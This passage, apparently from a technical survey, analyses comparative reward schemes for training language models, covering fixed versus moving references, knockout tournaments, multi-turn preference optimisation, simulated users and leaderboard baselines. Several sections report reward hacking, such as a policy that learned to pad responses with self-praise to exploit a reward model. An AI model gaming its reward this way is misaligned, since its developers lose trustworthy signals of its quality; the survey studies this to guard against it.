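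The log reward in the table is also an increasing function of the chance of winning, and is one of the choices of h that Zhang and Ranganath's conditions allow. This method also used a harder reference, set at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so its poor result doesn't show that the logarithm is a bad choice.

The raw-score baseline was probably weaker than it could have been, because these runs used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced hacking and improved the win rate.

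The reward model's predicted chances of winning tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and then became less reliable, so pushing the predicted win rate much higher would have meant exploiting the reward model's errors. This is a reason for caution with any reward computed from a model's own estimate of a win rate.

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues used four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on the raw score collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. With GRPO, which already rescales the rewards within each group, the results were mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score. It ended near 0.62 with PAR, while DPO reached 0.74. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was 0.84 with the raw score and 0.81 with PAR.

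Two of the researchers themselves judged 200 pairs of responses from the PPO runs that used PAR. They preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The researchers concede that PAR does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that training can run longer before the model deteriorates.

### Counting wins instead of using probabilities

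Wang and colleagues have a judge read both responses, and study how to turn its verdicts into a reward. They had found that a judge that writes out its reasoning was much better at ranking pairs than a conventional reward model trained on the same preferences. But a policy trained with the judge's probabilities was hardly better than one trained with the reward model's scores.

They trained judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,500 human preferences, including the annotators' written reasons. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples before reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each prompt it wrote eight responses, and the researchers compared three ways of rewarding them:

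- *Probability.* The reward is the judge's probability that the response beats one reference. The current policy writes the reference by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable word at each step.
- *Wins within the group.* Each response earns 0.1 for every one of the other seven that it beats.
- *Wins over anchors.* Each response earns 0.1 for every win over eight anchors, the references that a frozen model wrote in advance.

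The table gives the results with the larger judge, for a policy that reasons before answering. "Eight votes" means the judge compared each pair eight times and the majority decided.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Probability | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 |
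| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 57.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 |

WildBench has 1,024 user prompts and, unlike AlpacaEval2, scores each response individually. Wang and colleagues report these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain from counting wins is larger on WildBench than on AlpacaEval2, so the models didn't merely become better at winning comparisons. But a language model assigns the WildBench scores, and it could share some of the training judge's preferences. The MATH-500 benchmark avoids this problem because its mathematics problems have checkable answers. The score there was 41.2 with the probability reward and 47.8 with wins over anchors.

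The win-counting methods convert verdicts differently from the probability method, and they also use seven or eight different references instead of one. To check whether the additional judging explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method an equal number of judge calls. With the smaller judge, the probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2 when the calls were combined by majority vote and 30.1 when their probabilities were averaged. The two counting methods scored 36.4 and 35.8.

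The number of judge calls therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the variety of references might. The additional calls appear to repeat the comparison with the one greedy response, whereas the counting methods compare each candidate with several different texts. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the eight anchors, or counting wins over a single anchor, would separate the effect of variety from the effect of counting.

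### More votes and more references

In Wang and colleagues' tests with the smaller judge, performance rose steadily with the number of votes per comparison, although each further vote added less. Voting can remove only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. Jia and colleagues' judge of Chinese creative writing matched human preferences 57.5% of the time with one vote and 59.2% with eight. If its votes had been independent, a majority of eight would have been right about 66% of the time. Most of the judge's errors must therefore have recurred whenever it read the same pair.

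Adding references helped in a similar way. Eight or 16 references brought most of the improvement, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. For a response that would beat the frozen model's responses half the time, the standard error of its measured win rate is 0.18 with eight references, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. The first few references therefore remove much of the noise, while a large set requires far more comparisons and can't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

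Wang and colleagues suggest that with 256 anchors, many of the texts repeat each other. Repetition would explain a plateau better than a fall, because redundant comparisons add little information but don't remove any. Enlarging the set also doesn't change the expected mix of texts, since all the anchors come from the same model. The small fall could be variation between training runs.

The finding about the number of references also differs from that of Fu and colleagues, who found that one was enough. Their reward model gives each response a graded score, so even one reference yields a continuous reward. With yes-or-no verdicts, one reference allows only two reward values and eight allow nine. The number of references needed therefore depends on how much information each comparison provides.

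Wang and colleagues add more reference texts from the same frozen model, but never try a stronger or weaker model. Their results show that a modest number of references is useful, but not how good those references should be.

### Should the references move with the model?

Wang and colleagues prefer the anchors partly because they don't change. They argue that references from the current policy change as the model trains, which makes training less stable.

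Jia and colleagues argue the opposite. They first considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but concluded that it soon became too weak, because the model improved and then had to learn from comparisons with an outdated text. They give no figures to support this. References drawn at random from the current group improve along with the model.

Part of the dispute can be settled with algebra. Let π(y) be the probability that the current model writes response y, and let P(y beats y′) be the chance that the judge prefers y to y′. Suppose the verdicts are symmetric:

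P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1

This allows ties if each side gets half a win. Assigning the two positions at random makes it true on average even when the judge favours the first response. If the model supplies both the candidate and the reference, its expected win rate is

J = Σ π(y) π(y′) P(y beats y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Exchanging the names y and y′ doesn't change the sum, so J also equals Σ π(y) π(y′) P(y′ beats y). Adding the two expressions gives

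2J = Σ π(y) π(y′) × 1 = 1

so J is always 1/2, whether the model is excellent or terrible.

The gradient of J shows which small changes to the model would raise J. Since J is the same for every model, its gradient is zero, and an algorithm that followed it would learn nothing. The gradient is the sum of two parts, one from changing how the model writes candidates and one from changing how it writes references, and they cancel. Self-play methods must therefore hold the reference fixed when they take a gradient. They draw it from the current model but change only the probability of the candidate. The methods in the next section, which apply self-play to whole conversations, have to do the same.

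A small example shows the difference. Suppose the model writes a good explanation with probability q and a bad one otherwise, and the judge always prefers good to bad and splits equal pairs evenly. The model's win rate against itself is

q²/2 + q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 = 1/2

for every q. Against a fixed copy that writes good explanations with probability q₀, the win rate is 1/2 + (q − q₀)/2, which rises with q. The trainer can take a step that raises q, make a new copy, and repeat. The model might go from 10% good explanations to 90% while the recorded win rate stays at one half throughout.

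This weakens Wang and colleagues' formal case against moving references. They write the gradient as a policy-improvement term plus a "baseline drift term", which comes from the references' dependence on the model and cancels the first term. GRPO and similar algorithms leave out the drift term because they treat the rewards as constants and adjust only the candidates' probabilities. The remaining objection is that rewards from different stages of training aren't comparable. But GRPO compares candidates within one group at one moment, so if better references lower every reward by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the change.

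The symmetry argument also qualifies Jia and colleagues' claim that their advantages average zero without normalisation. They assign a reward of +1 only if the candidate wins every vote and −1 otherwise, so the expected value is below zero whenever the votes can split. The group's average can also be far from zero for any single reference, because the response chosen as the reference may be the best or the worst.

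They handle extreme references by discarding prompts with lopsided verdicts, meaning that about 13 or more agree in a group of 16. If the judge ranked the 16 responses without contradictions, a randomly chosen reference would be close enough to the top or bottom to trigger this filter about 40% of the time. The drawback of keeping the reference current is therefore that a single random reference is often uninformative for its own group.

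In principle, fixed references go stale, but how soon this matters depends on the training run. PAR uses fixed references, and the model it produced beat the starting model about 70% of the time. At that win rate, the quantity p(1 − p), which measures how well a comparison separates similar candidates, is still 84% of its maximum.

Using several anchors delays the problem further. If every candidate beats the frozen model's responses 95% of the time and the verdicts are independent, using eight anchors instead of one cuts the share of groups of eight candidates that give no signal from 66% to about 4%. Many of the updates would still reflect a single unlucky loss, however. At a 99% win rate, about half the groups give no signal even with eight anchors.

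The two teams also started from different kinds of model. Wang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a fine-tuned model, whose own responses would remain useful baselines for some time. Jia and colleagues' main experiment started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. On their in-house writing test, it scored 1.23 before training and 3.84 afterwards, while a fine-tuned model scored 3.31. Responses from that base model would soon have been easy to beat. Each team's preference may therefore have been reasonable for its own runs.

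### What the experiments say about fixed and moving references

Wang and colleagues report both counting methods for two policy models, with and without written reasoning, with and without voting, and for one of the policies with two sizes of judge. This gives 12 matched comparisons between counting wins over anchors and counting wins within the group. On AlpacaEval2, anchors did better in six comparisons and worse in five, with one tie, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. On WildBench, anchors did better in ten of the 12 comparisons, by about 1.2 points on average.

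This is mild evidence for the anchors, but the source of the references isn't the only difference between the methods. Each response is compared with eight anchors but only seven other members of its group. Anchor rewards can also reflect how little the responses in a group differ, which ranking within the group hides. If the judge is consistent, comparing eight responses with one another always gives them 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. After GRPO's normalisation, the best response gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, even if the eight are nearly identical. With anchors, eight nearly identical responses would win about the same number of comparisons, and if they won exactly the same number, the model would not change.

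With eight votes, the within-group method also corrects non-transitive verdicts. When verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm searches for the ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. The anchor method has no such step because it never compares the candidates with one another. A cleaner test would use eight separate references and the same counting rule throughout, and vary only whether a frozen or a current model writes the references.

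The choice of checkpoint, a saved version of the model, is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, compared each one's answers to 500 validation prompts with GPT-4o's, and kept the one with the highest win rate. This procedure closely resembles AlpacaEval2, so it favours checkpoints that do well on that benchmark. It also hides any instability, because a model that deteriorated late in training would be scored on its best earlier checkpoint. The final scores therefore can't test the argument for fixed references, which was that they made training more stable.

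The results from Jia and colleagues are even harder to attribute to the references, because their baseline, GRPO with a pointwise reward model, differed from their method in both the judge and the algorithm. On creative writing, their comparative judge agreed with human preferences less often than the pointwise model did (57.5% against 64.7%), but the policy trained with it scored higher on the in-house test (3.84 against 2.83). The pointwise model had rewarded long passages in which a response praised itself, and the policy trained with that model wrote about seven times as much of this text as the other policy. Some of the pointwise policy's responses also degenerated into gibberish early in training.

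This resistance to hacking is valuable, but it might come from the judge's written critiques rather than the moving references. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, human evaluators preferred the comparative version on 28 prompts and the pointwise version on 18, and had no preference on 120. This favours the comparative method, but evaluators had a preference on only 46 prompts, which is too few to rule out chance.

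### Knockout tournaments

Comparing every pair of responses in a group takes many more judgements as the group grows. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a knockout instead. They sample eight responses to a prompt, pair them at random, and let the winners advance through three rounds. Each win scores a point. A knockout takes seven judgements instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. They repeat the knockout with new random pairings, add up each response's points, and rescale the totals to between 0 and 1.

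A knockout isn't simply a cheaper estimate of the same reward, because it pays the winner far more than the others. Suppose the judge is perfectly consistent and the knockout runs many times. The expected points and GRPO advantages for the eight responses would then be:

| Rank in the group | Wins over the other seven | Advantage from wins | Average knockout points | Advantage from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
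| 1 | 7 | +1.53 | 3.00 | +2.32 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.09 | 1.43 | +0.61 |
| 3 | 5 | +0.65 | 1.00 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.22 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.65 | 0.29 | −0.64 |
| 7 | 1 | −1.09 | 0.14 | −0.80 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.53 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The ranking is the same, but the update concentrates on the best response, and the fourth-best gets a small penalty instead of a small reward. A single knockout also adds randomness, because the second-best response has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, where it loses and earns nothing.

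Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long research answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the answers against criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question. The team tested the trained models on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, using the same judge. The scores may therefore partly measure how well each model learned that judge's preferences, although the researchers report that the method also works with other judges.

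The experiments tested the pairwise knockout and a version in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four, each with one, two, three, four and eight repeats. Comparing responses gave a clear early advantage over pointwise scoring. After the first pass over the training data, the best of the ten tournament settings scored 52.3, the all-pairs method scored 46.3, and five pointwise methods averaged 39.0. After the second pass, the best tournament setting scored 55.1. The all-pairs method scored 50.6 and had lost its lead over pointwise scoring, since GDPO, a pointwise method that scores each criterion separately, had reached 50.7.

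The tournaments have a smaller advantage than their best results suggest. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers compared the best of ten tournament settings with only one all-pairs run. The average over all ten settings is 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, about one point above the all-pairs method each time.

Scores don't rise steadily with the number of repeats, even though more repeats should make the rewards more accurate. After the second pass, the pairwise knockout scored 50.2 with one repeat, 53.0 with two, 47.8 with three, 55.0 with four and 53.8 with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to an interaction between tournament design and training stage. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce it, and only repeated runs with the same settings would distinguish the two explanations. If chance can move a score by several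 points, the gaps of one or two points between fixed and moving references in Wang and colleagues' experiments would also need to be checked with repeated runs.

With three repeats, the pairwise knockout used 21 judgements per prompt and took 68 hours, while comparing all pairs used 28 and took 89 hours. Pointwise scoring took about 11 hours. Yang and colleagues warn against using the tournament reward to measure progress, because each response competes only with others by the same model. They used the external benchmark instead, which is necessary for any method whose references improve along with its candidates.

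## Training experiments on whole conversations

The value of a reply in a conversation often depends on what happens afterwards, whereas a judge can assess a single response as soon as the model finishes writing it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a trip but gives no dates or budget. A reply that only asks for the dates looks unhelpful next to a full itinerary, but it may prove the better choice once the user has answered and the chatbot has produced a plan that fits. Lang and colleagues use this argument to justify comparing whole conversations, and add the example of a car seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake until the sale closes.

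Most preference data can't capture such effects. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, notes that the two conversations in a pair often differ only in their final turn. Such pairs effectively compare single responses to the same long input. *InterMT* (2025), which studies conversations that mix text and images, distinguishes these pairs from pairs of complete conversations that share only an opening question.

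*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found that rewarding each reply separately can make the conversation worse. The experiment used simulated users, such as a child and an expert, and after five turns a language model scored whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. The best system used these scores to choose how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user.

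### One verdict on two finished conversations

Much of this work originates in Lang and colleagues' formulation, published at NeurIPS as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. As in the opening example, the judge gives a single verdict on two finished conversations from the same starting input, but here the current model produces both conversations.

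Training still has to work out which replies helped. The main algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), assigns each reply a value:

value of reply y after history s = P(the finished conversation beats a new one from the starting input) − KL penalty

The candidate continues from s, but the reference interaction restarts from the beginning, so the value also reflects how well the conversation went up to s. Suppose a teacher has lectured for five turns and the student is bored. If the teacher opens a discussion now, the resulting lesson beats a fresh one 30% of the time; if the teacher keeps lecturing, it wins 10% of the time. The discussion is the better reply, but it still wins less than half the time because the first five turns did damage. If the references restarted from the sixth turn instead, the current model would be compared with itself from the same position and would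 win half the time on average, however bad the position.

A second network predicts the final result from the conversation so far. Replies that raise the prediction become more probable, so training can use a single judgement at the end to reward or penalise individual turns.

Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO approaches a Nash equilibrium, the same kind of unbeaten policy that Nash learning from human feedback seeks. After t updates, the KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium is at most

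32HQ² / (α²(t + 1))

where H is the number of turns, Q bounds the size of the values and α is the weight of the KL penalty. The guarantee is weak at practical lengths. With ten turns, Q = 1, α = 0.005 and 50,000 updates, the bound is about 256, yet another result in the paper implies that the starting policy is already within 100. The proof also assumes exact values, and the version for language models drops one of the algorithm's stabilising terms. How well the method works is therefore a question for experiments.

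### The simulated classroom

Lang and colleagues built Education Dialogue, the simulated classroom from the opening example, by asking Gemini to write whole lessons, generating both speakers' lines together. They varied the topic, the student's and teacher's preferred styles, and how each reacted when the other wanted something else. Each topic allows 480 combinations of styles and reactions. They then fine-tuned two small T5 language models on these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. Gemini Ultra compared pairs of lessons the two models produced, and the researchers used its judgements to train both MTPO's preference model and a reward model for a multi-turn version of RLHF.

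They compared these methods with two ways of judging one turn at a time. In both, the teacher gives two alternative replies at the same point in a lesson:

- *Predicted.* Gemini sees the two replies and says which would lead to a better lesson.
- *Played out.* The teacher and student continue from each reply to the end, and Gemini compares the finished lessons.

For each kind of data, one model was trained with RLHF and another with Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO extends. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the method in each row beat the method in each column. The judge was Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model whose verdicts correlated with Gemini Ultra's. The figures are averages over three training runs per method.

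| | Starting model | RLHF, predicted | RLHF, played out | RLHF, whole conversations | MTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, predicted | 83.6 | – | 51.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| RLHF, played out | 80.3 | 48.5 | – | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Nash-MD, predicted | 65.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 32.8 | 28.1 |
| Nash-MD, played out | 67.6 | 34.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 29.8 |
| RLHF, whole conversations | 78.8 | 60.1 | 59.2 | – | 43.3 |
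| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 56.7 | – |

In direct comparisons, both whole-conversation methods beat every single-turn method. Lang and colleagues suggest that judges cannot foresee how one reply will affect the rest of a lesson. But playing the lessons out made almost no difference with RLHF, which suggests that this isn't the main problem. Their other explanations fit this result better. Judgements of played-out lessons reflect how the starting model would have continued, so they become outdated as the model changes. They also compare only lessons that share the same earlier turns. Chance may also matter, because a single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply's value.

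The table also shows that the choice of reference can change which method ranks higher. Against the starting model, RLHF on predicted verdicts wins 83.6% of comparisons and RLHF on whole conversations wins 78.8%. In direct comparisons between the two, however, the whole-conversation version wins 60.1%. This reversal doesn't prove that the judge violates Bradley–Terry, because a model's lessons vary in quality and averaging over them can also reverse an order. The direct result also varied between pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

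In a second evaluation, judged by Gemini Ultra, the whole-conversation methods' lead grew with model size, and there was no such reversal. The best variant of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF in 71% of comparisons between teachers with 770 million parameters and in 86% between teachers with 3 billion.

### References from a mixture

That variant, MTPO-τ, draws its references from a mixture of the current model and the frozen starting model. The mixture's probability for each reply is proportional to

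(current model's probability)^(1 − τ) × (frozen model's probability)^τ

with τ = 0.0375. MTPO-τ beat plain MTPO 56.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between pairs of runs. Lang and colleagues conjecture that a model trained by self-play becomes nearly deterministic, so that its two lessons are almost identical and the verdict says little. The mixture would then help by making the lessons more varied.

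The explanation is plausible, but the mixture changes the probabilities only slightly. If the current model gives the less likely of two words a 1% chance and the frozen model gives it 50%, the mixture gives it about 1.2%. Over 100 such choices, the chance of picking the less likely word at least once rises from about 63% to 70%.

The 56% is also not a clean test of the references, because the three whole-conversation methods each used a different weight for the KL penalty, between 0.0025 and 0.01, and the researchers tried several values of τ for the variant, which gave it more chances to do well. The paper is inconsistent about where the mixture applies. In one passage it applies only to the reference, but in the update rule it applies to both sides. Varying τ with everything else fixed, and reporting a measure of how similar the paired lessons were, would test the conjecture directly.

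### Car sales, where a true reward exists

In Car Dealer, a simulated negotiation from an earlier benchmark, one model sells a car to another. The reward is the sale price, whereas a lesson's score can't be checked against a correct answer. Lang and colleagues gave some sellers access to the price, or to comparisons computed from it, throughout training. The other sellers learned from a model fitted to comparisons collected in advance.

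| Method | Training signal | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | the price itself | 58.4 |
| MTPO | comparisons computed from the price | 57.1 |
| RLHF | reward model fitted to comparisons | 53.2 |
| MTPO | preference model fitted to comparisons | 58.6 |

Each figure is the average of five runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.2 or ±0.3. The model therefore learned nearly as much from comparisons as from the price itself, although the 1.3-point gap between the first two rows is larger than the intervals.

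MTPO's advantage over RLHF in the last two rows can't come from a failure of Bradley–Terry, because the researchers used that formula to generate the preferences from prices. They suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. Something else may also be involved, since MTPO did better with the fitted preference model than with exact comparisons, even though the fitted model can't be more accurate.

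### After the conversations diverge

After the model's first reply, two conversations from the same starting input may have little in common beyond their topic.

The user's replies vary, partly by chance. One verdict therefore can't separate the effect of that chance from the quality of the teaching, as with the student who loses patience in the opening example.

Conversations also differ in length, because one user gives up after three turns and another continues for 15. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) adjusts for this by normalising for length within the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper also addresses a second problem, which the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. In ordinary DPO, a normalising constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's term is subtracted from the other's. In a conversation, the constants for later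 replies don't cancel because each depends on that reply's history, and the histories no longer match.

Averaging over several references reduces only part of the noise. Suppose luck adds an independent error with variance σ² to the score of every conversation. If the trainer subtracts the mean score of k references from the candidate's score, the variance of the result is

σ² + σ²/k

The first term comes from chance variation in the candidate, which adding references cannot reduce. The second is the references' contribution, which is inversely proportional to k. The total variance is 2σ² with one reference, 1.25σ² with four, and still just above σ² with a million.

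If every candidate in a group is compared with the same references, subtracting GRPO's group mean already removes the effect of chance variation in the references, but chance variation in the candidates remains and can change their ranking.

Running m conversations from the same candidate reply reduces the variance to σ²/m + σ²/k. With a total of eight conversations, one for the candidate and seven for the references give a variance of 1.14σ², while four for each give 0.5σ². If one reply is better than another by 0.5σ and the errors are normally distributed, running one conversation from each reply ranks them correctly 64% of the time. Four conversations from each raise this to 76%, and 16 raise it to 92%.

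### Branching from a later turn

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUEL, a method that keeps more of the conversation constant by moving the point where the two conversations being compared separate. The current model first holds a conversation with a user. The trainer then picks a turn at random, returns to the history just before the model's reply, and has the model reply again. Both versions run to the end, and a reward model scores each complete conversation separately, with each serving as the other's reference.

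The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other, given how the current model would continue. Unbiased means correct on average, so any single difference still contains luck from both continuations. REFUEL then adjusts the model to minimise

[(1/η) × (log ratio for reply 1 − log ratio for reply 2) − (score 1 − score 2)]²

A log ratio is the logarithm of the new model's probability for a reply divided by the old model's, and η sets the size of the update. Because both replies follow the same history, they share a normalising constant, which cancels. REFUEL therefore needs no second network to predict the outcome.

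The histories also come from the current model. If a trainer takes them from a stored dataset, the model learns to continue conversations that another model began, and may do badly when following its own earlier replies. Gao and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to simulate the user. GPT-4 compared 500 conversations with those of the starting model. The table below gives win rates in per cent. REBEL is the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

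| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| REBEL, current model's histories, last reply only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, stored histories, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

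Gao and colleagues emphasise that their small model overtakes the large one after the third turn. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points are weak evidence at best. The large model is still ahead on average. REFUEL also trained the small model with the same simulated user as the test, so the model may have learned what suits that user.

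A second experiment fixes the user's questions in advance, which removes chance variation in what the user says. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. On UltraInteract, a dataset that includes complex reasoning tasks, it won 79.6% to the best alternative's 73.4%. REBEL with stored histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, which supports using the model's own histories. REFUEL's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a simulated user who reacts. But a user with fixed questions never answers a request for clarification, so this experiment can't test the situation that motivates whole-conversation training.

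No experiment here compares REFUEL with MTPO, so it is unknown whether restarting the reference from the beginning, as MTPO does, improves on branching from a later turn. Gao and colleagues left out methods that need a second network because of how much computation they require.

### Comparing long attempts by agents

More recent work applies similar comparisons to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Each attempt is long, so comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. In *ArenaRL* (2026), the current model makes one attempt by greedy decoding and the judge compares every other attempt with it, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of attempts. However, two attempts that do about equally well against this reference are hard to tell apart. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of reference only to seed a knockout tournament.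 It turns the final ranking into rewards, then assigns credit to individual steps. Greedy decoding removes the model's own randomness from the reference, but a tool or a user can still respond unpredictably.

Opponents can also differ between attempts. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which compares written chains of reasoning instead of conversations, each new attempt faces three finished ones, two from the extremes of the ranking and one from the middle. A raw win rate would depend partly on which opponents were available, so the method fits Bradley–Terry scores. These correct for opponent strength to the extent that a single hidden score for each attempt explains the verdicts. *Multi-Step Preference Optimization via Two-Player Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2024) avoids that assumption in multi-turn training because human preferences can be non-transitive.

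*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead compares only attempts at the same task that had the same result. Its agents write software, and an automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeds. The current model acts as the judge. Among failures it picks the one that made more useful progress, and among successes the one that solved the problem more cleanly. It also labels each preference as slight, clear or strong. These preferences provide a training signal even when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO could learn nothing from the check alone. The full record of an attempt can be too long for the judge to read at once, so the judge may see a summary, and anything the summary omits can't affect the verdict.

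### Simulated users and a machine-written standard

In the classroom experiment, Gemini generated the original lessons and Gemini Ultra judged which were better. Lang and colleagues say they aimed to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, not a human rater's. The 86% win rate is therefore strong evidence that MTPO-τ can optimise a given preference, but it doesn't show that students would learn more chemistry.

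The judge's instructions widen the gap, because they call for criteria other than whether the student understood the topic and do not mention accuracy. One sample lesson wrongly lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War, and the student ends by saying that he understands. Testing real students before and after the lesson would measure how much they learned, which this preference signal does not measure.

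The simulated student is another limitation. It was trained on lessons in which Gemini wrote both parts, so it may be unusually easy or hard to teach in ways that no human is. The teacher practises with this one student for 50,000 updates and could learn its quirks.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users can differ from real ones in customer-service conversations from a mobile app. In the real conversations, 51.24% of users gave their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the same users, the share ranged from 5.8% with Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 79.7% with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Such errors would affect training as well as evaluation. If a trainer rewarded only this outcome and each conversation had the same 5.8% chance of success, about 62% of groups of eight conversations would contain no successes, and the model would learn nothing from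 them. At the real users' rate, fewer than 1% of groups would be all successes or all failures.

Chen and colleagues trained a better simulator by comparing it with people. The model in training is the user, and the reference interaction is a real conversation that began with the same user profile and the same first message from the assistant. For each, the simulator produces eight conversations. No judge chooses a winner. The reward measures how closely each conversation follows the human one, using a score at every turn for how willing the user seems to commit. One part checks whether the final scores match. Another compares the two sequences:

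trajectory reward = η × exp(−a × (D + b × |difference in length|) / length of the human conversation)

D is the total mismatch after dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that move at different speeds. If the human's scores are 1, 2, 2, 4 and the simulated user's are 1, 2, 4, the warping pairs the single 2 with both 2s and D is zero. Only the difference in length then lowers the reward. The factor η penalises users whose scores hardly change, and a and b are fixed weights. GRPO compares the eight total rewards, and turns that lead away from the human sequence are rewarded less or penalised more.

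The resulting 7-billion-parameter simulator gave its contact details in 50.5% of conversations, whereas a simulator trained only to imitate real conversations did so in 12.2%. People shown a real and a simulated conversation side by side identified the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with more than 98% when general-purpose models played the user. The detailed alignment contributed less than the main result suggests. Removing the trajectory reward lowered the F1 score only from 79.4 to 78.3, where F1 measures how well the simulator predicts which users give their details.

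A real conversation is a more credible reference than one written by a model, but its course still depends partly on chance. The same customer might have left early on another day, and a simulator that did so would lose reward for plausible behaviour. Chen and colleagues partly allow for this in evaluation by grouping 3,866 real conversations into 762 sets of similar users, about five per set. Training still uses one human reference for each simulated user. Claude-4.5-Sonnet inferred the turn-by-turn scores from the text, so they aren't purely human.

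Even an imperfect simulator may be adequate for ranking assistants. Seven assistants talked to the trained simulator and to people playing customers in 100 situations. The assistants were ranked in each setting by the share of customers who gave their details, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.955. However, the people were acting, and persuading a customer to share a phone number isn't the same as helping them. A language model also rated the quality of the seven assistants' replies, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with the ranking by simulated success, which is too weak to rule out chance with seven assistants.

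## Leaderboard experiments that change the baseline model

Training experiments rarely change the references without also changing something else, such as the judge, the update rule or the number of comparisons. Leaderboards, which rank finished models, allow a cleaner test. Every model answers the same prompts, and a judge compares each answer with one baseline model's answer. Researchers can change the baseline model while keeping the prompts, answers and judge the same, and see how the ranking changes.

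### Why leaderboards use one baseline

Comparing each model with a single baseline saves money because it requires fewer judgements than comparing every pair. For M models, it takes M − 1 judgements per prompt instead of M(M − 1)/2. With 22 models, that is 21 judgements instead of 231.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library that runs several such benchmarks, lists the usual baselines. AlpacaEval uses the GPT-4 version from late 2023. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, first used an older version of GPT-4. Its second edition uses o3-mini for 500 hard prompts, such as programming and mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative-writing prompts. An early benchmark described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared every model with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

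Comparing each model only with a baseline can work nearly as well as comparing all pairs. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models on the first Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The rank correlation was 0.94 when the judge compared all pairs and 0.93 when it compared each model only with the older GPT-4. But the models varied widely in strength, and agreement with the human ranking fell sharply when they counted only pairs of models with similar human ratings.

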